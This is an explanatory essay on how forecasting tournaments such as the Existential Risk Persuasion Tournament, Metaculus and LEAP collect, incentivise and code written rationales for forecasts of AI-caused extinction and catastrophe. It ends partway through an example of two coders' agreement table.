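# Written forecaster rationales in tournaments on existential risk

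## What a forecasting rationale is, and the tournament that collected the most on extinction

A forecasting rationale is the text a forecaster or team writes to explain a probability. The largest collection of rationales on human extinction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Forecasters in the XPT estimated the probability that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median superforecaster answered 0.38%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with FRI, quotes a reason one team recorded for low answers: "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult". The team added that even a superintelligent system that was already killing people would need enormous resources to track down enough of them.

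The sentence gives a reason that a reader couldn't infer from the number alone. A forecast of 0.38% could come from someone who doubts that anybody will build such a system this century, or from someone who expects it to be built and to kill a great many people, but not nearly everyone. News of a sudden technical advance should raise the first person's forecast, but it need not change the forecast of someone who expects people in remote villages to survive. The team's reason also applies much better to extinction than to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and the median superforecaster did give that lesser disaster a higher chance, 2.13%.

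The organisers also wanted rationales for a practical purpose. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that a policymaker can hardly act on a "black box number" from strangers on the internet. He pointed to the American intelligence agencies, which made little use of crowd forecasts despite their accuracy, partly because decision-makers wanted the explanations behind them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), the proposal that preceded the tournament, notes that a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons, or wrong while understanding the main forces at work. This problem is acute for extinction forecasts, because if nothing happens by 2030, forecasts of 0.0001% and 0.02%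 will both look accurate.

A superforecaster is a person selected for an accurate record on short-run questions, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost in a year. A domain expert is a participant recruited for knowledge of a risk rather than for a forecasting record. The median forecast is the middle one when all the forecasts are put in order. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 2% and 50%, the median is 0.4%, while the mean is above 10%. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but readers who see only the median can't tell that anyone gave that answer. An update is a change in a forecaster's probability between two points in time.

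### Who took part, and what they did

In the summer of 2021, Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant to run the XPT. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his book *The Precipice*, and people were widely citing its table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare with Ord's estimates.

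The tournament drew 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar lists 88 superforecasters for the AI risk questions, and the write-up does not explain the discrepancy. About 500 people applied after FRI approached academic laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. Research assistants then judged which applicants were experts, and in which fields. The organisers recruited more experts on AI than on topics such as climate change because more of the questions concerned AI. Even so, the "domain expert" medians on AI risk come from only about 30 AI specialists.

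Karger calls this a convenience sample. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted two figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, against 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have affected the superforecasters, since three of them told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Neither group is a random sample of its profession, though it is hard to say which way this shifts the medians.

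The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's forecasts. FRI then put them into teams, with superforecasters separate from experts but experts from all fields together, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next it merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants argued in writing on an online platform, and no calls were required. They gave reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and Karger puts the resulting text at more than five million words.

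Teams also wrote summaries of the arguments their members had made for higher and lower forecasts. The quotations in Hadshar's write-up come from these team rationales, including the one about killing all but 5,000 people. A sentence in a team rationale therefore shows that somebody on the team made that argument, but not that the person who drafted the summary believed it or that it changed anyone's forecast.

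Every participant answered the questions on extinction and catastrophe, which had target dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives a total of 172 questions, presumably counting each target date separately.

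The organisers spent about six months on definitions. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction, and forecasts of such different things cannot be compared. In the XPT, extinction meant that humanity died out or fell below 5,000 people. Catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Neither definition covers a world in which most people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Ord's "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, does include that outcome, so his estimate of 10% for AI over roughly the same century covers more outcomes than the XPT's 0.38% or 3%. The definition also shapes the rationales. For example, an argument about isolated tribes is strong evidence against the population falling below 5,000 but has little bearing on permanent loss of control.

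### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

For the short-run questions, FRI held money in escrow to pay the most accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 20% has an expected score of 0.16 when reporting 20% and 0.20 when reporting 40%.

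FRI paid separate cash prizes to the forecasters whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Karger and colleagues had sketched a more demanding measure in their proposal. They would credit a rationale with the average improvement in its readers' Brier scores after they read it. If a reader moves from 30% to 50% and the event then happens, the reader's score falls from 0.49 to 0.25 and the rationale gains 0.24. If the event does not happen, the score rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and the rationale loses 0.16. The measure would penalize persuasive rationales that made forecasts worse, but it cannot be calculated until the outcome is known, which will take decades for the question about 2100. Teammates can vote without waiting for an outcome, but their votes measure how useful they found a text, not whether it improved their forecasts.

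For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Suppose Mara, a superforecaster, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and predicts that Tom, an AI expert, will say 3%. Tom says 4% and predicts that Mara will say 0.5%. Mara's prediction is off by one percentage point, for a squared error of 1. Tom's is off by half a point, for a squared error of 0.25, so Tom wins, and the organisers can pay him the same day. In the XPT, each participant predicted the median answers of two groups, the superforecasters and the experts.

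Mara's 1% and Tom's 4% earn them nothing in this scheme. The XPT's headline medians come from people's own beliefs, which Karger describes as unincentivised, while the money for long-run questions depended on their predictions about others.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) set out the method's original form, in which forecasters give a single number and are scored by its squared distance from the median of another team. If I expect the other team to research the question carefully, my best prediction of their answer is whatever I would conclude from careful research myself. But careful work is not the only stable outcome. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all write 0 without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search,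 or all write 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by deviating alone. The first two outcomes stop being stable if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expects that anyone else who does it will reach the same answer.

The incentive can also lead forecasters to misreport their beliefs. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic scores better by giving a more optimistic forecast than they believe. One who has found an important but obscure article scores better by ignoring it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues respond that large teams rarely miss such information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Large teams therefore help with facts that people can look up, but they seem to help less with a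 novel argument, which the other team may encounter and still reject, and they don't correct errors that both teams share.

Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. They told one group that a prize would depend on Brier scores, a second that it would depend on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On a standardised error scale where lower is better, the median was −0.53 under Brier scoring, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the random draw. A second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, slightly favoured Brier scoring. Reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as scoring against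 actual outcomes for forecasts less than four weeks ahead, but whether it would do so for forecasts 78 years ahead is unknown.

The question matters because people who scored well on this measure in the XPT gave lower risks. Hadshar reports that among the top fifth of reciprocal scorers, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for domain experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the distant future, these lower numbers deserve extra weight. But a high score could also come from knowing the other forecasters or holding a typical view. Superforecasters beat experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. Karger, Rosenberg and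 colleagues (2025) also found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts. A person who assumes that others share their view will score worse the further that view is from the median, whether or not it is correct.

### The headline forecasts and the puzzle

The medians for AI were as follows.

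| AI risk question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' forecast for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their forecast for catastrophe by then is between five and six times as high. But the two groups gave nearly identical forecasts, of about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid strikes. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that history provides better evidence of how often these events happen than it does for other risks. AI has no comparable record, so the forecasters had to rely on arguments.

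The participants had four months to exchange those arguments, and prizes for doing it well, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues wrote that "neither side materially moved the other's views". They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities as they weigh each new piece of evidence. They find it less puzzling if the participants were looking for support for what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions whose outcomes could not embarrass them for decades. The five million words could help test this interpretation.

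What such a test can show depends on what a rationale is evidence of. A rationale may record the considerations that produced the writer's forecast. It may record the case the writer expects to persuade other people, which the XPT's prizes gave participants a reason to write, and which could leave out a hunch or unstated deference to Ord's table. Or it may be evidence of skill, if people who reason in certain ways on paper also tend to forecast well, whatever they conclude. If the team's passage about the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 humans gives the grounds for a forecast, a convincing account of how an AI system could reach isolated populations should raise that forecast. If the writer chose the passage because it would appeal to teammates, the forecast might not change even if the account fully answered the passage. If the passage is evidence of skill, its truth matters less than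 whether people who write such passages turn out to be accurate on questions that resolve.

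## Collecting rationales: how prompts, payments and platforms shape what people write

The conditions in which forecasters write a rationale partly determine whether it gives their real grounds or a case made for teammates. Someone who writes alone, before seeing any other forecast, has less reason to write to impress than someone competing for a prize for useful explanations. When rationales are optional, forecasters will mostly write them when they have something to add or dispute. The XPT, the public forecasting website Metaculus and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by FRI, differ on all of these points. If an argument is common in one collection and rare in another, the difference may therefore reflect how the rationales were collected more than what people believe.

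### Assigned questions and team summaries in the XPT

The XPT's organisers advertised for participants who would commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They also described teams writing explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction", so participants knew from the start that they would be writing to persuade.

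Every participant in the XPT had to answer the extinction questions, so the tournament collected text from people who would have said nothing on a voluntary platform. The advantage is that the record isn't limited to enthusiasts. But one biology expert later wrote that on the AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting", as they had little to contribute. If people like this gave reasons, they may well have borrowed them, and a tally would count each borrowed argument as independent support. Another participant, who dropped out early, recalled that it was tedious to reword the same general scepticism for about 60 slightly different questions. A count of passages across the whole tournament would include that one doubt many times.

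The tournament's policy on hazardous information may also have kept some arguments out of the rationales. The biology expert, who had given higher risks of biological catastrophe than the superforecasters, thought the policy was part of the reason they weren't convinced. A thin rationale about engineered pathogens could come from someone who had better evidence but wasn't allowed to share it. This is probably less of a problem for AI, where most of the arguments were already public.

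Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion over too many questions. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions out of 59 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would rather have argued about a few cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast on the main question. His examples were when advanced AI would become dangerous if nobody had aligned it, and how suddenly it would pass from human to superhuman ability. He said the discussion had mostly stopped after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

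Other participants complained about low effort. One, whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster but who denied being one, said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. This participant also said that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. Another reported that some forecasters incoherently gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and that one predicted fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. A third said that most of the best discussions came in the later stages. These are anecdotes from a handful of people who chose to comment online, and teams evidently differed.

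The high dropout rate among the experts partly supports the complaints. But the tournament's five million words average about 30,000 per participant, so at least some people wrote a great deal. A few careless answers have little effect on a median, though they can have more effect on a team rationale, where the remark about God could be given the same weight as an argument that ten people had worked through.

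According to one participant, FRI recognised that the format was poorly suited to the deeper disagreements about AI and arranged a follow-up exercise on them. This exercise addresses McCluskey's complaint about focus better than the complaints about effort.

### What forecasters saw before they wrote

Even the reasons that XPT participants wrote before joining a team were subject to outside influence. The documentation for the question on AI gave them seven earlier estimates from individual forecasts and expert surveys. Four of these were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%.

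Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer close to a figure one has just seen. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, fairly close to the cluster of earlier estimates. One reader of the results suspected that the experts had been reluctant to stray from that cluster, while the superforecasters, at 0.38%, had resisted anchoring. A participant whose own forecast was 22% similarly suspected that people took Ord's 10% as the pessimists' position and didn't want to seem crazier than that. But many of the experts moved in the same circles as the people who had produced the earlier estimates, and they might have answered about 3% without seeing the list. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers would have had to show the list to only a random half of the participants.

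FRI did find that presentation had a very large effect on the public's estimates. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to fill in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage, and showed them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million, a drop by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

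The follow-up changed both the response format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. Some readers thought the format caused most of the effect, because people see percentages in election forecasts and odds in lotteries. Others pointed to the examples, several of which were extremely unlikely events. One reader proposed separating the two by giving one group the lightning and president examples as percentages and another group everyday risks as odds.

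An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament itself, because most of the experts had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% had shifted by a factor of only a thousand, it would have become roughly 1 in 260,000.

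Asking for odds instead of a percentage might change a forecaster's estimate without changing the written rationale. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is extremely unlikely because people live in so many remote places might write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds, and give the same sentence about remote places both times. That sentence explains why the number is low, but not why it is 1% rather than 1 in a million. Showing forecasters a list of earlier estimates may also affect their rationales. A forecaster who has just read "5%" may explain only why they think that is too high or too low, and never defend 5% as a starting point. FRI did not publish reasons from the two public surveys that would allow a comparison, so this remains a conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

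### Voluntary comments on Metaculus

Metaculus launched in 2016 and lets any registered user forecast and comment, but doesn't require users to explain their forecasts. Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus observed in *Predictions as Public Works Project* that forecasters find it laborious and repetitive to write out their information but much easier to dispute someone else's, and that most discussion on the site consists of such disputes. The comments may therefore include little about considerations that everyone accepts and a lot about minor disagreements.

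Seeing the crowd's forecast first can also affect what people write. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site hides the Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't bias later ones. Users can also choose to keep it hidden. After the opening period, readers of the comments generally can't tell whether a writer had looked at the Community Prediction first.

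Metaculus has tried several ways of making long comment threads usable. In November 2023 it introduced Community Insights, in which the language model GPT-4 summarised the comments on busy questions, grouping them by the forecasts they supported. The grouping keeps some of the connection between reasons and forecasts that an ordinary summary would lose. It also adds a layer of interpretation, because the model selects which arguments represent each group. The current FAQ covers the site's other comment features but does not mention these summaries, so Metaculus may have dropped them.

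Chevalier planned to collect base rates (how often similar events have happened before), arguments and other considerations in a structured form, so that readers would not have to work through thirty enormous comments. Metaculus now has a similar feature. Users can attach "key factors" to a comment, and others vote on how much impact each factor has. For example, one key factor displayed under a 2025 question about how many Patriot missile batteries the United States would agree to send to Ukraine was "Other countries primarily supplying Ukraine". This is quick to read and easy to count, but it omits the evidence for the factor and how much the writer thought it should lower the forecast.

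Metaculus uses the votes to rank comments in a weekly competition, which it announced in August 2025. Upvotes and "change my mind" votes each count for 40% of a comment's ranking and key factors for 20%, with a bonus for comments that do well on several measures. Only votes from the first seven days count. To score key factors, Metaculus gives 2 points for a vote of low impact, 3 for moderate and 5 for high, averages the votes on each factor, and adds up the averages. A comment with four factors that everybody rates low therefore scores 8, while one with a single factor that everybody rates high scores 5. If users respond to this incentive, they will tend to split their reasoning into more factors.

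The "change my mind" vote is more useful for research. It grew out of a button that Metaculus (2025) introduced so that users could quickly revise a forecast after reading a persuasive comment. Combined with a record of the user's forecasts before and after, it would let researchers link a particular text to a particular update, which they can't do with the XPT's team rationales. But users can cast the vote for any change of mind, including one in the wrong direction, and people who want to win have a reason to write comments that attract it. Metaculus has also offered money for comments, with $5,000 in prizes in its 2025 AI Pathways Tournament. It also employs "Pro Forecasters" to write rationales for clients, and chooses them partly for their history of clear comments. Their texts are probably better than the average comment, but they are a poor guide to what ordinary users were thinking.

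### Repeated surveys of the same people

LEAP has a stable panel but no public argument. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes its aim as learning what experts and the public believe about AI and why. At its launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and plans to run monthly surveys for three years.

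The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation. Experts and superforecasters wrote a little over 600,000, so most of the text presumably came from the public. If all 399 experts and superforecasters had answered every wave, they would have written about 500 words each per wave, spread over several questions. That is enough for a main reason and perhaps one qualification per question, but not for the exchanges in which XPT participants had to answer objections. One advantage of the short answers is that their writers aren't trying to persuade teammates.

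The panel's main advantage is that it can question the same people again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and suggests that repeatedly questioning a consistent panel may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP began in June 2025 but did not ask again about anything from its first wave until its eighth, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). By then panelists could have read FRI's published results from the earlier round, so an update might reflect the panel's own median as well as events in the world.

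LEAP's questions also differ from the XPT's. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Reasons for expecting an event on that scale have little to do with the difficulty of killing nearly everyone, so pooling them with XPT rationales as "AI risk" would be a mistake.

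Some LEAP questions are less direct and ask panelists to predict later judgements. One asked what percentage of the expert panelists would agree, at the end of 2030, that particular weaknesses are serious cognitive limitations of the best AI systems. A panelist could answer with an argument about AI or about the other panelists, who may be slow to concede a point. After readers objected to the account of one such question in *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the post and the underlying report.

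Summaries also cause disputes. FRI's fifth wave asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on FRI's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that FRI's blog post made them sound more bullish than they were. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company maintains that the full report contained qualifications that the post left out. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how people see the contest between AI and superforecasters, but its recommendation to read the full report is sensible.

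### Whether platforms waste the reasoning

In 2024 FutureSearch, a company that builds an AI forecasting system, argued that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final numbers, but that the forecasting community discards most of them. The company blamed incentives. Tournaments typically set 30 or more questions because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters statistically. A competitor with a spare hour gains more by roughly correcting a neglected question than by deepening the argument on one they have already answered. Some forecasters who presented their reasoning at public events said they had spent longer preparing the talk than they would on a typical tournament question with a large prize.

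FutureSearch wanted published forecasts to include facts with links to primary sources, reasons that people on opposite sides had worked through and written up together, and models with numbers that readers could change. It complained that AI forecasts gave readers "a lot of vertically stacked arguments", a phrase borrowed from the economist Tyler Cowen, and no way to see how the conclusion would change if one of them failed. A summary of a crowd's comments doesn't solve this, because the people in the crowd haven't settled their disagreements.

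Commenters objected that rationales are expensive to produce and that numbers alone can be useful when the source has a good record, as with weather forecasts. Even without a record, they argued, readers can use numbers to spot large shifts in opinion and find disagreements worth discussing at length. One commenter worried that FutureSearch's definition was so broad that it covered all research, and proposed counting a text as a forecasting rationale only if it is closely tied to a numerical forecast. FutureSearch conceded that detecting shifts was probably the best case for bare numbers, but reported that senior decision-makers tend to glance at a chart of past accuracy and then ask how they are supposed to use the forecast.

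The weather comparison is weak for extinction, since nobody has a record of forecasting it and nobody will get one by 2100. Another comment, from someone working for FutureSearch, gives a better reason to keep the text. Suppose two analysts each say there is a 70% chance that a wanted man is in a certain building. If both started from 50% and relied on independent evidence, the odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, and the combined probability is about 84%. If both relied on the same informant, it is still 70%. A reader needs their reasons to know which figure to use. Similarly, thirty AI experts who answer about 3% could have thirty separate reasons, or they could all have read the same list.

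### Rationales that AI systems write

FutureSearch's system now writes some of the published rationales. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts probabilities from experts and Metaculus beside forecasts and written reasons from three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Bright Line Watch is a group of academics who monitor American democracy, and its questions are about politics, but the same layout could easily be used for questions about AI risk.

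Such a page shows the experts' number alongside a machine's reasons, which a reader may wrongly take as an explanation of the number. The dates also differ. According to Bright Line Watch, Mantic produced its forecasts on June 16, the expert survey closed on July 27, and the Metaculus figures come from August 11. A gap between Mantic and the experts might mean that they weighed the arguments differently, or only that something happened in the six weeks between their forecasts. The machines' reasons also don't come from the most accurate forecasters available. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026) found that Metaculus' professional forecasters still beat individual bots as of May.

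People also use AI to help with rationales they submit under their own names. The RAND Forecasting Initiative advises forecasters to use a model such as ChatGPT or Claude to find gaps in their reasoning, and to credit the model they used. In its example, a forecaster gives an 11% chance that Vladimir Putin will leave office before March 2023, mostly on grounds of health. Claude's feedback includes a useful request for evidence behind the component estimates, but also a suggestion that Putin might lose an election, when none was due in the period. The Initiative also recommends phrases that top forecasters often use, such as "My forecast may be wrong due to…", and suggests letting the model show where to put them. This may make rationales clearer, but it will also make such phrases weaker evidence that the forecaster looked for ways to be wrong.

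A collector who wants later researchers to be able to test any of this should store the following with each rationale:

- When the author wrote it, and when they made the forecast it explains.
- The author's forecast immediately before and after writing, and after each later exchange.
- Everything they had seen by then, including the response format, example probabilities, earlier estimates, other people's comments and the crowd's median.
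- Whether one person or a team wrote it and, for a team, who drafted it and how many members made each argument.
- What the author could win by writing it, and any rule about what they had to leave out.
- Which AI system helped, if any, and whether it supplied arguments or only edited the prose.

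## Sorting the arguments into categories

To find out which arguments are common, and whether people with high forecasts argue differently from people with low ones, researchers code the rationales, or assign passages to categories by stated rules. An argument category is a class of reasons, such as doubts that anyone will build advanced AI in time. Coding takes a lot of judgement, but if the researchers publish their rules, other people can repeat the work and see where they would have decided differently.

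### The procedure

Researchers first collect the rationales. For the XPT's forecasts on AI, outsiders can most easily get the extracts from team rationales in the footnotes to Hadshar's write-up. Each extract is labelled with a team number, from 336 to 344, and the question the team was answering (question 3 for catastrophe, question 4 for extinction). Hadshar picked the extracts to illustrate arguments, so they can show that a team made an argument but not that it didn't. Hadshar also leaves the full account of when advanced AI might arrive to a companion write-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, so anyone who counted only the extracts on AI risk would probably undercount arguments about timing.

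The researchers then choose the unit to code, which can be a passage, a person or a team. A passage is usually the shortest stretch of text that gives one complete reason, which may be a clause or a whole paragraph. If the unit is a person, coders read everything that person wrote on a question and record whether each argument appears at all, so an argument counts once per person however often they repeat it. If the unit is a team, coders do the same with the team's summary.

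Each category needs a definition, a rule for what to exclude, and an example. A category called "remote survivors" might include any passage that gives people's location as a reason some would survive, and exclude passages that mention only how hard it is to kill billions of people. Team 344's point that two million people live in the Sahara would be the example. Without the exclusion rule, some coders would include team 338's remark that it would be "extremely difficult to kill everyone", and others wouldn't. Researchers usually try their definitions on a small sample, rewrite the ones that cause problems, and then stop changing them.

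Two coders categorize the texts independently. Ideally neither sees the forecasts, because a coder who knows that the writer answered 0.01% may read an ambiguous sentence as reassuring. The researchers measure how well the coders agree before the two talk to each other, because agreement after they have settled their differences wouldn't show how reliable the coding was. The coders then discuss their differences or hand them to a third person, and the researchers count the final codes.

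### What a count of teams means

Nine teams appear in Hadshar's footnotes. On the extinction question, Hadshar quotes seven of them as arguing either that killing nearly everyone would be very hard or that people in remote places would survive. These counts don't establish that about three-quarters of the forecasters thought so.

A team rationale may include an argument that only one member made. If each of the nine teams had twenty members, an argument in seven summaries could have come from as few as seven people (4% of the total) or as many as 140 (78%). The number of teams therefore measures how widely an argument spread across the tournament's separate discussions, but not how many people believed it.

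The wording sometimes gives a slightly better idea of how many people made an argument. Team 339 called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people "perhaps the most common argument" against extinction, while team 341 attributed a similar point to "some team members". Team 342 named two people who distrusted the forecasts of a prominent pessimist. A careful coder would record these details separately instead of treating every mention as equal.

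Counting passages causes a different problem, because teams reused their text. Teams 341 and 342 each used nearly the same sentence about the limits of current AI methods in its catastrophe rationale and its extinction rationale, so a count of passages would include each team's sentence twice.

### How Hadshar grouped the arguments

Hadshar sorted the teams' arguments under six questions and listed the main arguments for and against within each. Arguments "for" support a higher forecast of risk. Hadshar describes the first two questions as the core of the debate.

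| Question | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Would anyone develop sufficiently advanced AI in time? | 4 | 3 |
| Are there plausible mechanisms for it to cause catastrophe or extinction? | 3 | 4 |
| Would it have incentives to do so? | 4 | 2 |
| Would it emerge suddenly? | 2 | 0 |
| Would it be misaligned, meaning that its goals would conflict with what people want? | 4 | 2 |
| Would humans empower it? | 3 | 2 |

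The scheme is helpful because its questions roughly follow the steps by which AI might kill people, so a reader can see which step a forecaster is disputing. An alphabetical list of topics such as "nanotechnology" and "regulation" wouldn't show this.

The table counts the distinct arguments in Hadshar's lists, treating all the suggested mechanisms as a single argument. There are 20 arguments for and 13 against, though the median superforecaster thought extinction from AI by 2100 very unlikely. The counts are consistent with that forecast because they don't reflect how much weight a forecaster gives each argument. A forecaster can accept most of the 20 and still think that one of the 13 is nearly decisive.

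The empty cell is also hard to interpret. Teams argued that progress would require several new breakthroughs, which Hadshar lists under the first question but which is also at least partly a reason to doubt a sudden jump. So even if no team argued that advanced AI would emerge gradually, the zero doesn't show that nobody disputed sudden emergence.

Hadshar's questions also overlap elsewhere. Hadshar quotes one passage from team 341 under mechanisms, incentives and sudden emergence. It describes an AI that does its own research, becomes more capable, gains control of more resources and uses them to improve itself further. The passage concerns mechanisms, and self-improvement is a standard reason for expecting a sudden jump. It fits incentives less well, because the team describes what the AI could do with more resources but says little about why it would want them. A passage can reasonably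 go in several categories, as long as readers know that the category totals will add up to more than the number of passages.

The write-up doesn't report how many people or teams made each argument, what qualified an argument as a "main" one, or whether more than one person did the sorting and, if so, how often they agreed. It also doesn't link the arguments to individual forecasts. Hadshar's scheme is therefore a good first draft of the categories, but readers can't use it to tell whether doubts about mechanisms were more common than doubts about timing. Avital Morris, writing with FRI about its next steps, described a plan to analyse the tournament's five million words and find out which types of argument went with accurate forecasts. Researchers would need to code each person's arguments separately to do this, because a team summary has no accuracy record of its own.

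### Arguments that point the other way

Coders also have to record whether an argument supports a higher or a lower forecast. One XPT team got this wrong in its own rationale. Team 343 described an AI that doesn't set out to destroy humanity but makes the Earth uninhabitable for people by cooling it, because computers run better at low temperatures. The team labelled this as an argument for lower forecasts. Hadshar noticed the mistake and listed the passage among the arguments for higher ones.

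The write-up doesn't explain how the mistake happened. Whoever drafted the summary may have been misled by the passage's opening, which says that the AI "does not intentionally destroy humanity", or may have pasted the passage into the wrong list. Either way, a researcher who relied on the teams' own labels would have counted a route to extinction as a reason to expect survival. Checking whether two coders agreed would not have revealed the error if both had relied on those labels.

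A better rule is to ask whether the event in the question would become more or less likely if the passage were true. The answer is obvious for team 343's cooling planet. The rule also works when an argument's direction depends on the question. Team 337 thought that AI systems were more likely to control humans than to destroy them. That is a reason for a lower forecast of extinction but a higher forecast of the permanent loss of control that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

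The rule still doesn't settle how to code passages that mention an argument in order to reject it. Hadshar quotes team 343 on two possible mechanisms for catastrophe, tiny machines and novel pathogens. Most of each passage consists of bracketed doubts about whether an AI could make such things and deploy them on the necessary scale. A coder looking for mentions of pathogens would count the pathogen passage as support for higher forecasts, though the team's comments mostly support lower ones. The simplest solution is to add a code for "raised and disputed" and count those passages separately.

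### Two coders and a hundred passages

Team 338 worried that humans might not act quickly enough "to rein in a suddenly-out-of-control AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work people can. Hadshar lists the passage under the question of whether humans would empower AI, as a reason to expect humans to lose control of it. But the team also describes the loss of control as sudden, so the passage could go under sudden emergence.

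Suppose two coders, Ruth and Omar, are categorizing a team's rationale about control that assumes sudden emergence without arguing for it. Ruth marks both the control and sudden emergence categories, because the team's worry depends on sudden emergence. Omar marks only control, because the team gives no reason to expect sudden emergence. Omar's reading is better if the researchers want to collect reasons for expecting sudden emergence, while Ruth's is better if they want to find everyone whose forecast depends on it. The researchers need to make clear in the category's definition which reading they intend.

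Suppose the definition doesn't, and Ruth and Omar go on to code 100 passages for sudden emergence.

| | Omar marks it | Omar doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth marks it | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ruth doesn't | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

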